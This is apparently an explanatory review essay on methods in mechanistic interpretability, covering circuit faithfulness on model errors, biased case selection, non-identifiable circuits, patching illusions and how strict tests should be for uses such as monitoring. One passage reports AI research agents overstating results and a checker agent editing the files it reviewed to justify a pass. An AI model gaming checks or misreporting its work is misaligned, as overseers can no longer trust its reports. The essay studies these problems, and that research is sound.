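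The circuit agrees with the model much less often on the model's errors than on its right answers, and near-ties between the two names explain little of this gap. Models tend to make errors when the two names have almost equal logits. A small disturbance can then reverse the choice, so any circuit will look worse on such sentences. To check whether this explained the gap, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a sentence that the model got right by a similar margin (within 0.1 logits), which they could do for 805 of the 884 errors. Among these pairs, the hand-built circuit under mean ablation agreed with the model on 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors, so the gap shrank only from 84 percentage points to 80. The model's choice therefore made little difference to the circuit's choice in near-ties, where the circuit picked the right name about 95% of the time when the model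 did and about 85% of the time when it didn't.

Confidence explains more of the gap in other cases. Under resample ablation, matching right answers to errors by margin cut the hand-built circuit's gap from 50.5 points to 31.3. Matching reversed the gap for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, which answered science questions from ARC Challenge. That circuit reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers with margins as small as those of the errors.

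In another exception, from the docstring task, one automated circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors under mean ablation and 65.6% of its right answers. The gap between these two rates can mislead on its own. Switching from mean to resample ablation cut the hand-built docstring circuit's gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mostly because the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

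The rarity of errors in the search data only partly explains why circuits reproduce right answers better than wrong ones. On ARC Challenge, Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the questions used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In a separate experiment on IOI, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in one automated search. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers.

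### What the hand-built circuit leaves out

These results could mean that the model's errors are noise, with no mechanism to find. Zhang and colleagues tested this by searching for heads that would make the hand-built circuit reproduce more errors while keeping its right answers. They considered 3,574 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence, and added 63. They then froze the enlarged circuit and tested it on 26,000 sentences not used in the search, including 225 that the model got wrong.

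Adding the heads raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions with the same structure reached 17.3% to 41.3% on errors. Pushing the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, by enough to lose as many right answers, reached 20.4%. The added heads therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong. On 5,200 fresh sentences, however, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point that Zhang and colleagues had allowed during the search.

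Part of that information comes from the object in the sentence, which has no role in Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit. When the added heads were made to read the object's position as if it held a different word, such as "snack" instead of "bone", the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. This result fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the circuit did especially badly with certain objects, although neither study shows which property of the object matters.

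The 137 errors are also a favourable sample, because Zhang and colleagues traced the mechanism only in cases that the enlarged circuit had already learned to reproduce. The circuit still missed 56 of the 225 errors, and those 56 may have other causes.

### The case for filtering

Researchers have a good reason to leave out prompts that the model gets wrong, because they can study the parts that carry out a capability only when the model is using it. If a model answers "47 + 36 =" with 71, it may not have added, in which case ablating a head can't reveal which part did the adding. For the same reason, the invented registration for L12H5 left out sums that the model got wrong.

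The defence also applies to some of what Zhang and colleagues found. The 26 heads might implement IOI correctly while other components interfere in a few sentences. A circuit that gets those sentences right would then describe the capability well, even though it poorly describes the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe reproducing errors as a necessary test for explanations of behaviour, but a claim that certain heads identify indirect objects is narrower than such an explanation.

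If the test includes only prompts that the model answers correctly, the published claim has to be limited to those cases. Such a test can support the claim that certain heads add two-digit numbers in sums the model gets right, but not the broader claim that these heads explain how the model adds. Someone who wants to know why a model makes mistakes, perhaps because the mistakes are dangerous, needs the broader claim, and evidence for the narrower one would not help them.

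Keeping only questions that the model gets right also makes every ablation look harmful. In the coin-toss example, half the original answers were wrong, so some changes improved the score. If the researcher had filtered the questions this way, ten changed answers would mean ten new errors, and ablating any of the 1,024 useless heads would lower the score by 10 points. The drop would appear again on new questions if the researcher filtered those too, but comparing the head with random heads would expose the mistake, because ablating them would lower the score just as much.

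Very easy tasks have the same effect as a strict filter. Zhang and colleagues left out the addition task in the MIB benchmark because the model made only seven errors on the public test questions, and an artificial multiple-choice task because it made five. They left out greater-than because earlier researchers had reported that GPT-2 small always gets it right. On tasks like these, nobody can tell a circuit that reproduces the model from one that only solves the problem. Many standard examples of circuits come from such tasks.

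### One template, one dataset, one model

A thousand prompts from one sentence template provide much less evidence than a thousand independent cases. Suppose a circuit works perfectly in 12 of 15 templates and fails completely in the other three. A researcher who picks one template at random and fills in a thousand pairs of names has an 80% chance of reporting a perfect score, and adding more names doesn't change that chance. Testing one prompt from each template would reveal all three failures.

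The effect can be just as strong when the prompts are real text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used a standard way of guessing what a neuron represents, which is to find the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the pattern they found depended on where the sentences came from.

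- In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event.
- In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket.

A researcher who used only the Quora questions would have found clear and consistent evidence for a song neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that each neuron they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across their four datasets.

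In one experiment, two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activations, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept, so a pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron stands for one.

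Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences together. Each dataset occupies its own region of the model's internal space, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and therefore similar. They did find some directions that tracked particular words in more than one dataset, so a neuron's apparent meaning isn't always a product of the chosen dataset. The study involved no ablation, so it is more relevant to claims about what a component represents than to claims that a capability depends on it. BERT is an old model, but researchers still label components using the examples that activate them most.

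The choice of model can also favour the claim. When Nguyen and colleagues removed heads to improve performance on Arithmetic, SmolLM3 gained 13.1 points but Qwen2.5 3B gained only 1.4, partly because it started at 89.5% and had less room to improve. Readers of a paper on SmolLM3 alone would have overestimated how much removing heads can help.

### The metric that worked and the results that appear

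A researcher who tries several measures and reports only the best one is selecting cases after the fact. Someone who tested the hand-built IOI circuit with all three ablations in Zhang and colleagues' table could accurately report a faithfulness of 0.956 and omit the 0.644. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing each of five independent measures, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one. The chance is lower when the measures use the same prompts and tend to agree, but still above 5%. Pre-registration addresses this problem within a single study.

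Selective publication can also favour the claim. If 20 teams each test a different useless head at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If only the successful teams publish, readers will see a confirmed head and have no way of knowing about the failures.

Few papers report how many cases the researchers tried, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) do in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, diagrams that partially trace the model's steps from prompt to response. The graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They state that the examples in the paper are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". One example is a couplet in which the model appears to choose the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts writing the line that ends with it. They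 found signs of such planning in about half of the poems they investigated.

Lindsey and colleagues defend the selection by calling their cases existence proofs. The argument is sound for a limited claim, since one genuine case is enough to show that a model sometimes plans a rhyme. They also labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of their interventions, and tried to run those experiments only after settling on a case. The selection of prompts therefore need not have inflated the result for any one prompt.

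Readers can't tell from the researchers' figures how common the mechanisms are. Where the researchers found no planned word, the model may not have planned one, or the tool may have missed it, and they say they can't tell which. The estimate of a quarter also rests on their own rough judgement of which explanations were satisfying. It is still far more useful than no estimate, because readers can see from it that they shouldn't expect an equally clear explanation of the next prompt they try.

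### Looking for confirmation

Researchers can choose favourable cases without being dishonest. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six people got it right the first time they announced an answer. Those who guessed wrong had mostly proposed sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for "numbers that go up by two". Those sets also fitted the true rule, so they couldn't expose the mistake.

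Language models also favour tests that fit their guesses. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Wason's task to eleven models, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. All eleven proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it. The most one-sided, Qwen3 32B with reasoning, proposed about one contradicting test for every seven that fitted. Models that tried to contradict their guesses more often also tended to find the rule more often. This matters because AI agents now do some of the research into which parts of a model implement a capability. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, state that they used OpenAI's Codex to write the code for all their experiments.

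Two instructions in the prompt raised the average success rate of the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. One told the model to construct a set of numbers opposite in some respect to its last one. The other asked it to find two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. This second instruction made several of the non-reasoning models perform worse. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule 73% of the time without either instruction, so the rates for current agents may be quite different.

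Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge an old objection to Wason's reading of his results, which is that testing cases that fit a guess isn't always a bias. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, such a test can refute the guess. The same holds for attention heads. Suppose a researcher believes that a head adds two-digit numbers. Testing more sums will reveal whether it handles only sums without carrying, but not whether it copies any number in the prompt. A near miss such as "Copy out: 47 + 36" will reveal the copying.

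In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability research by rerunning the code, and applied it to 30 projects, 20 of which AI agents had carried out. One of these AI agents, asked to replicate the IOI study, concluded that its results strongly supported the circuit. But the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent took the published conclusion from its training data. Another agent called a circuit important although ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation.

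A third agent calculated its main metric on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. This choice happened to weaken the claim, since the correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset. Undisclosed selection is a problem even then, because readers can't tell whether it strengthened or weakened the claim.

Bai and colleagues' three human judges, who were also authors, agreed with the checker more than 80% of the time. In early runs, though, the checker sometimes edited the files it was supposed to be checking to justify a pass. An agent that reviews another agent's work may share its bias toward favourable results.

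### Choosing cases fairly

Random sampling is the simplest protection, but the researcher first has to decide what to sample from. For a claim about adding two-digit numbers, the researcher should list the kinds of wording the claim covers, sample from all of them, and pick the numbers at random. If some important cases are rare, a plain random sample will contain too few of them. For example, a thousand IOI sentences would include only about nine that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues solved this by drawing 100,000 sentences, keeping every error and about a tenth of the rest, and weighting the results where they needed an overall average.

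The next protection is to search for components on one set of questions, the discovery set, and use a separate held-out set only to test them. Nguyen and colleagues did this when they looked for heads whose removal improves a model's performance. Their discovery sets had 2,000 questions each, except for the coding task, which had 374. On these they scored every head in each model (576 or 672, depending on the model), then 165 combinations of the best ten. The held-out sets had between 500 and 10,042 questions.

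With more than 700 candidates for each model and task, the best score on the discovery set would probably have shown a gain even if no head mattered. The smaller gains on the held-out questions were about as large as luck could produce in such a search, so the discovery scores alone would have been almost no evidence for them. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether a different discovery set would have led them to the same heads.

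A held-out set protects only against quirks of the discovery set that it doesn't share. If both sets come from one template, a circuit that depends on the template will pass on both. Zhang and colleagues kept the name pairs in their search data out of the data they used to choose the final circuit. For a claim about a capability, holding out whole templates would be better. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

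Finally, researchers should report every case they tried. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts by whether the full model gets them right, using the same division for every circuit and ablation, and reporting agreement and the number of prompts for each group. When there are more than two possible answers, they suggest counting how often the circuit corrects an error and how often it makes a different one. Their appendix lists the other methods they tried for recovering errors, including those that improved agreement on errors only by losing right answers.

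A full report on a head such as L12H5 would give the number of sums drawn and the number dropped because the model got them wrong. It would also list every template, model, ablation and metric the researcher tried, with the result for each. If the head passed with three of eight templates, the paper could still describe those three in detail, as long as it also included the results for the other five.

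## Different components that pass the same test

Suppose a circuit passes tests on held-out prompts from many templates and beats random circuits of the same size. A second circuit, made of different components, might do equally well on the same tests. Comparisons with random circuits can't rule this out, because they show only that good circuits are uncommon.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They asked whether an exhaustive search would find only one such explanation. In later work, some of them instead measured how much circuits change under bootstrap resampling.

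### Searching every circuit in a tiny network

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A full explanation must identify which neurons produce the output and what each one computes. They searched for explanations in both orders, starting with the neurons in one and with the computation in the other.

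- Circuit first. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each neuron in those circuits, they then listed the logic gates that its activations could represent.
- Algorithm first. They took two ways of computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks for "A without B" or "B without A". They then looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results, and tested each by swapping values in from other inputs.

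| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits always give the right answer? | 85 |
| How many interpretations fit those circuits? | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| How many of the two algorithms fit the network? | Both |
| In how many places do they fit? | 159 |

(A diagram in the paper gives 25 interpretations, which doesn't match the text.)

One neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher chooses which activation values count as true. Suppose the activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does.

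As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, which gives some hope that training on many tasks also reduces it in language models. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

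These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four input combinations and one yes-or-no output, so it's an easy test to pass, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. A circuit in GPT-2 has to match the model over thousands of possible tokens, which is harder. But GPT-2 also has vastly more possible circuits, too many for anyone to search them all. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

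Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem either. In the researchers' experiments, selecting for simplicity never left just one explanation, and they question why a completely different candidate should be rejected for having one more neuron. This is another reason to write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit". There may be no fact about which of the 85 circuits the network uses, since all the connections run at once in the intact network.

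### When the translation does the computing

The algorithm-first approach depends on a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually assume the translation is linear, so that each variable corresponds to one or more directions in the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the translation can be any reversible function. One of its tests uses the IOI task.

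1. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If the giver is the second, the algorithm answers with the first name, and vice versa.
2. The researcher runs the network on "Mary and John found a mango. John gave it to", translates its activations, and replaces the part that should hold the variable with the value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver.
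3. The researcher translates the result back into activations and lets the network finish. The algorithm now predicts "John". If the network does too, that counts as a match.

The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Sutter and colleagues trained the translation to make this as high as possible.

A sufficiently flexible translation reached 100% on Pythia language models whose weights were still random. It also achieved a good fit on the two smallest trained models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. A random network can't be carrying out the algorithm, so the 100% score must have come from the translation.

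They also prove that a perfect translation exists between any algorithm and any network, given five assumptions.

- The possible inputs are countable, as text is.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce any desired output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

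Given these assumptions, the translation can act as a lookup table. It can recover the input from the activations, look up the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and choose activations that produce that answer. The second and third assumptions are the most open to dispute, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that at least one of them fails in some settings. The experiments on random networks don't depend on the last assumption.

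One reply, which the researchers also make, is that the theorem shows that a translation exists, not that it would work on new inputs. When they tested the IOI translation on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. Holding out sentences but not names hadn't exposed this problem, because translations still scored 100%.

Another reply is to allow only linear translations, to which the proof doesn't apply. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score of a linear translation rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But the score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear translation can learn part of the task. Researchers also need a reason to believe that the model stores the variable linearly, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their inclination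 to believe this.

The theorem matters much more for claims that a model stores a variable in some direction or subspace than for claims about whole attention heads. Researchers often find such directions and subspaces by optimisation, whereas ablating a head involves no trained translation that could learn the task in place of the model.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

Linear methods can mislead in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a single direction can change a model's answer by a route the model never uses. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

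hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third unit carries the signal. The first also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching the third unit changes the hidden units to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5, as expected. But patching along a direction that combines the first and second units equally changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is otherwise always 0. From the output alone, the researcher could conclude that the network stores its input in the first two units.

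Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal GPT-2 small uses to determine which of the two names to ignore in IOI sentences. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, trying to make the model give the wrong name. They used gradient descent to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute much, and another in the residual stream just after that MLP. They also removed the part of each direction that can't affect the output.

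| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Share of answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

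A fall of 100% would make the two names' scores equal on average. The MLP direction appears to carry nearly half the signal, but it loses most of its effect when the part of it that shouldn't matter is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect after the same removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are facts about how networks distribute information, not illusions. They applied the same test to the third unit in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the genuine carrier. Part of that direction also cancels out in the output. After they removed this part, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction would fail the test too.

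The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the rest of the direction at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction. The test treats the two directions alike with either calculation, so it can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the axes makes the directions swap roles.

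Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they take to mean that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components usually contribute to the same task, and three components that each moved the logit difference by half would together reliably change the answer. Their reasoning seems right for a circuit like the one for IOI.

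The result for the whole MLP matters most for a localisation claim. When the researchers replaced the MLP's entire activation with the values it produces on the other sentence, the model became slightly more confident in the right name. So the MLP doesn't normally pass on the signal that the single direction appeared to carry. Alternatively, it could carry two versions of the signal that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept this as an equivalent description, but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such pairs.

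Here, a component that the model doesn't use for the task looks important. Self-repair can cause the opposite error by making a component that matters look useless. The direction might still be useful to someone who only wants to control the output. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once each side states whether it wants to control the model or describe how it normally works.

### Two disputes between rival explanations

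Researchers have occasionally tested two published explanations against each other. In one case, both explanations were of small networks trained to multiply elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of shuffling five cards. Multiplying two shuffles means doing one after the other, which has the same effect as a single shuffle that the network has to identify. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that these networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that they use cosets, which are sets of related group elements, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to third place.

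*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as its main example of why the field needs better auditing. Both papers had passed peer review and looked credible, yet they contradicted each other. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) showed that each paper was partly right and that their results weren't comparable because their methods differed.

Evidence for one account could look like evidence for the other. In the simplest matrix for a shuffle, each cell stands for one card and one place, and holds a 1 if the shuffle moves that card to that place and a 0 otherwise. The shuffles that move a given card to a given place form a coset, so each cell also records whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. An experiment that only finds activity matching those cells therefore fits both accounts.

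Wilson Wu and colleagues also used a harder test. They turned their explanation into a mathematical proof that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and checked how good a guarantee it gave. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. An explanation that leaves out part of the mechanism can still correlate well with a network's activations, but it's much harder to prove anything from it.

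The other dispute is about how language models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Two proposed explanations are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in 12 models.

Some heads score highly both as induction heads and as function-vector heads, so ablating the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Researchers who studied only induction heads could attribute to them damage that comes from this overlap. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also ablated each kind while leaving the shared heads intact. Ablating induction heads then did much less damage, but ablating function-vector heads still did harm, especially in larger models.

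Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training and change later. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, may help the model learn the function-vector mechanism. The components a model needs to learn the skill could therefore differ from those it uses once trained.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is the better one when two circuits both pass (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, preprint, October 2026). They ran four automated discovery methods on four tasks, including IOI and greater-than, and compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method.

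They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the greater-than task, a correct answer. Both measurements used resample ablation. In 13.2% to 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the discovery method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the second measure.

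Most of these mistakes were small. On average, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model only 0.9 to 2 percentage points less often than its rival, or on one or two fewer prompts in a hundred. With a test set of that size, some of the reversals are probably due to chance.

Other ablations gave much worse results. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues altered known circuits by replacing some of their components. Faithfulness measured with zero ablation ranked the worse of two altered greater-than circuits higher 53.4% of the time, and in those cases the circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 points. With resample ablation, the ranking was wrong only 4.4% of the time. Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because they always measured the circuits' answers with resample ablation.

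A circuit is "worse" here if it agrees less often with the model's answers, whether or not it is further from the model's true mechanism. The study also included ten artificial models with known mechanisms. In one of them, zero-ablation faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit. With resample ablation, the error rate on the same task was 1.1%.

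Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to ablation, which replaces the signals a circuit normally receives from the rest of the model. To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored some of the missing signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, but counted a success only if the same restoration also worked on the second set of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing signals was enough. A small difference in faithfulness between two circuits may therefore reflect how much ablation disrupts each one, so it isn't a sound basis for choosing between them.

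### Stating the assumptions behind a claim

Economists who claim that one thing causes another usually have to state the assumptions that rule out other explanations. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability papers to do the same. Under their proposal, a paper would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
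4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what happens to the conclusions if the key assumptions fail.

For the IOI circuit, they would have wanted Wang and colleagues to state the assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching doesn't switch on a parallel circuit, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The second assumption failed for the MLP direction in layer 8. Their complaint that Wang and colleagues never engaged with parallel pathways is a little unfair, because the completeness test was designed to catch parallel circuits that a researcher had missed.

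The evidence that papers omit such assumptions comes from two audits. In the first, one person examined ten hand-picked papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In the second, two people classified 30 papers using only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They found no such section either, but this information would rarely reveal one. They also judged that between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim, a wide range because they often disagreed. Lin and Liu accept that their samples can't show how common the problem is in the field.

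Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a claim's wording should match what its method can show, and their larger sample is better evidence that papers overclaim. Lin and Liu would also require authors to state what else must be true for a claim to hold. They recognise that authors could satisfy this requirement with boilerplate, and a list of assumptions doesn't show which explanation is right. But a critic can use the list to look for rival explanations. For example, if a claim assumes that patching opens no new pathway, the critic can check whether patching the whole component has the same effect.

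### Finding a case where the rivals disagree

When two explanations pass the same tests, a researcher can decide between them only by testing an input or an intervention for which they predict different results.

The patching results for IOI include a good example. The signal in the residual stream could mean "ignore John" or "ignore the second name". Both readings predict "Mary" for the sentence "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They predict different answers when the residual stream from "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to" is patched into that sentence. If the signal refers to the name itself, it still means "ignore John", so the answer should stay "Mary". If it refers to the name's position, it now means "ignore the first name", so the answer should change to "John".

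The model's answer changed to the wrong name in 54.8% of Makelov and colleagues' patches of this kind. This is strong evidence against the account based only on names, although the signal may also carry some information about the name. Patching the whole residual stream is also a better test than patching a direction found by optimisation, because the values come from a real sentence and no one has trained the intervention to succeed.

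The same approach works for the XOR neuron that could be an OR gate or an AND gate. A researcher could copy its activation from a run where only one input is 1 into a run where both are 1. If the neuron is an OR gate, this replaces "true" with "true" and should change nothing. If it's an AND gate, this replaces "true" with "false", and the output should change if the rest of the network depends on that value at that point. Listing the neuron's activations for all four inputs would not show which gate it is.

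To compare two explanations fairly, a researcher has to test both with the same prompts, ablation and score, and the circuits should be similar in size. If the two share components, the researcher should test the parts that differ, as Yin and Steinhardt did. Each side should also register its prediction before the test.

Some pairs of explanations may agree on every case anyone can think of. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. A researcher who finds two such circuits can report both and say which tests they passed. The difference between them may still matter if someone later retrains the model or uses it on inputs that neither circuit was tested on.

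## How strict the test should be for different uses

If a researcher can't tell which of two circuits a model uses, either may be good enough for choosing the next experiment, but not for arguing that the model is safe. A stricter test rejects more false claims, but it usually rejects more true ones as well.

### The cost of a stricter test

Suppose researchers test 1,000 localisation claims, and 100 of them are true. The test accepts 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. It therefore accepts 80 true claims and 45 false ones, so only 64% of the accepted claims are true.

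If the researchers lower the false-positive rate to 0.5%, they accept only four or five false claims. The number of true claims they accept depends on how much data they have.

| Test | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false-positive rate | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.5%, same data | 46 | 54 | 4.5 | 91% |
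| 0.5%, 1.9 times the data | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 95% |

(The figures for the stricter test assume a one-sided test with normally distributed errors.)

With the same data, the stricter test avoids about 40 false acceptances but adds about 34 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a false claim is more than about four fifths as harmful as rejecting a true one. Nearly doubling the data avoids this trade-off. But if the ablation doesn't suit the claim, more prompts only make the wrong answer look more certain.

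The right level of strictness also depends on where the claims come from. If a search covers 1,000 attention heads and only five of them matter, the 5% test will pick out four real heads and about 50 irrelevant ones. With enough data to still find those four, the 0.5% test will pick out about five irrelevant heads. But if half of the claims tested were true, 94% of those accepted by the 5% test would be true. A head found in a broad search therefore needs a stricter test than one researchers already had good reason to suspect.

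### What an error costs in each use

| Use | Cost of accepting a false claim | Cost of rejecting a true claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the next experiment | Some wasted work | A real mechanism may go unstudied | A lenient pass mark on a small sample |
| Editing a model | The edit fails or damages other capabilities | Researchers miss a good place to edit | The edit itself, compared with edits elsewhere |
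| Monitoring a model | Missed misbehaviour and false alarms for as long as the monitor runs | A worse monitor, or none | Error rates on inputs unlike those used to build the monitor |
| Supporting a safety argument | Someone may deploy a dangerous model | Delay, or reliance on other evidence | A strict test that covers the worst cases and that outsiders can repeat |

A lenient pass mark is fine for choosing experiments, because the next experiment will often expose a mistake. But it must still be possible for the claim to fail. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition, and their most important recommendation is to state clear, falsifiable hypotheses. They show how to improve a claim about neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves.

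- "These neurons are the foundation of how the network functions" can't fail, because "foundation" could mean almost anything.
- "If such neurons are important, we should find some" can fail, but finding them says little about whether the network relies on them.
- "Ablating them will lower accuracy" predicts the result of a specific intervention.
- The strongest version predicts that accuracy on round objects will fall in proportion to how selective the ablated neurons are for curves. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, in which case ablating those directions should do more damage.

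The strongest version needs more careful thought than the vague one, but not necessarily a much larger experiment. Leavitt and Morcos also give an example of what can happen without such tests. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision, and researchers had applied them to medical images. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that many of these methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps looked sensible partly because they emphasised edges, which people also notice.

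Monitoring raises a different problem, because every input gives a monitor a chance to make an error. Suppose ten conversations in 100,000 involve misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 80% of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It will catch eight and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A claim about which component causes the misbehaviour doesn't determine these rates, even if the claim is correct. A monitor can also work by reading a component that has no causal role, as long as that component's activity reliably accompanies the misbehaviour.

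Understanding a signal doesn't guarantee that it will stay reliable on new inputs either. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features meant to be easier to interpret. The team predicted that classifiers built from a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

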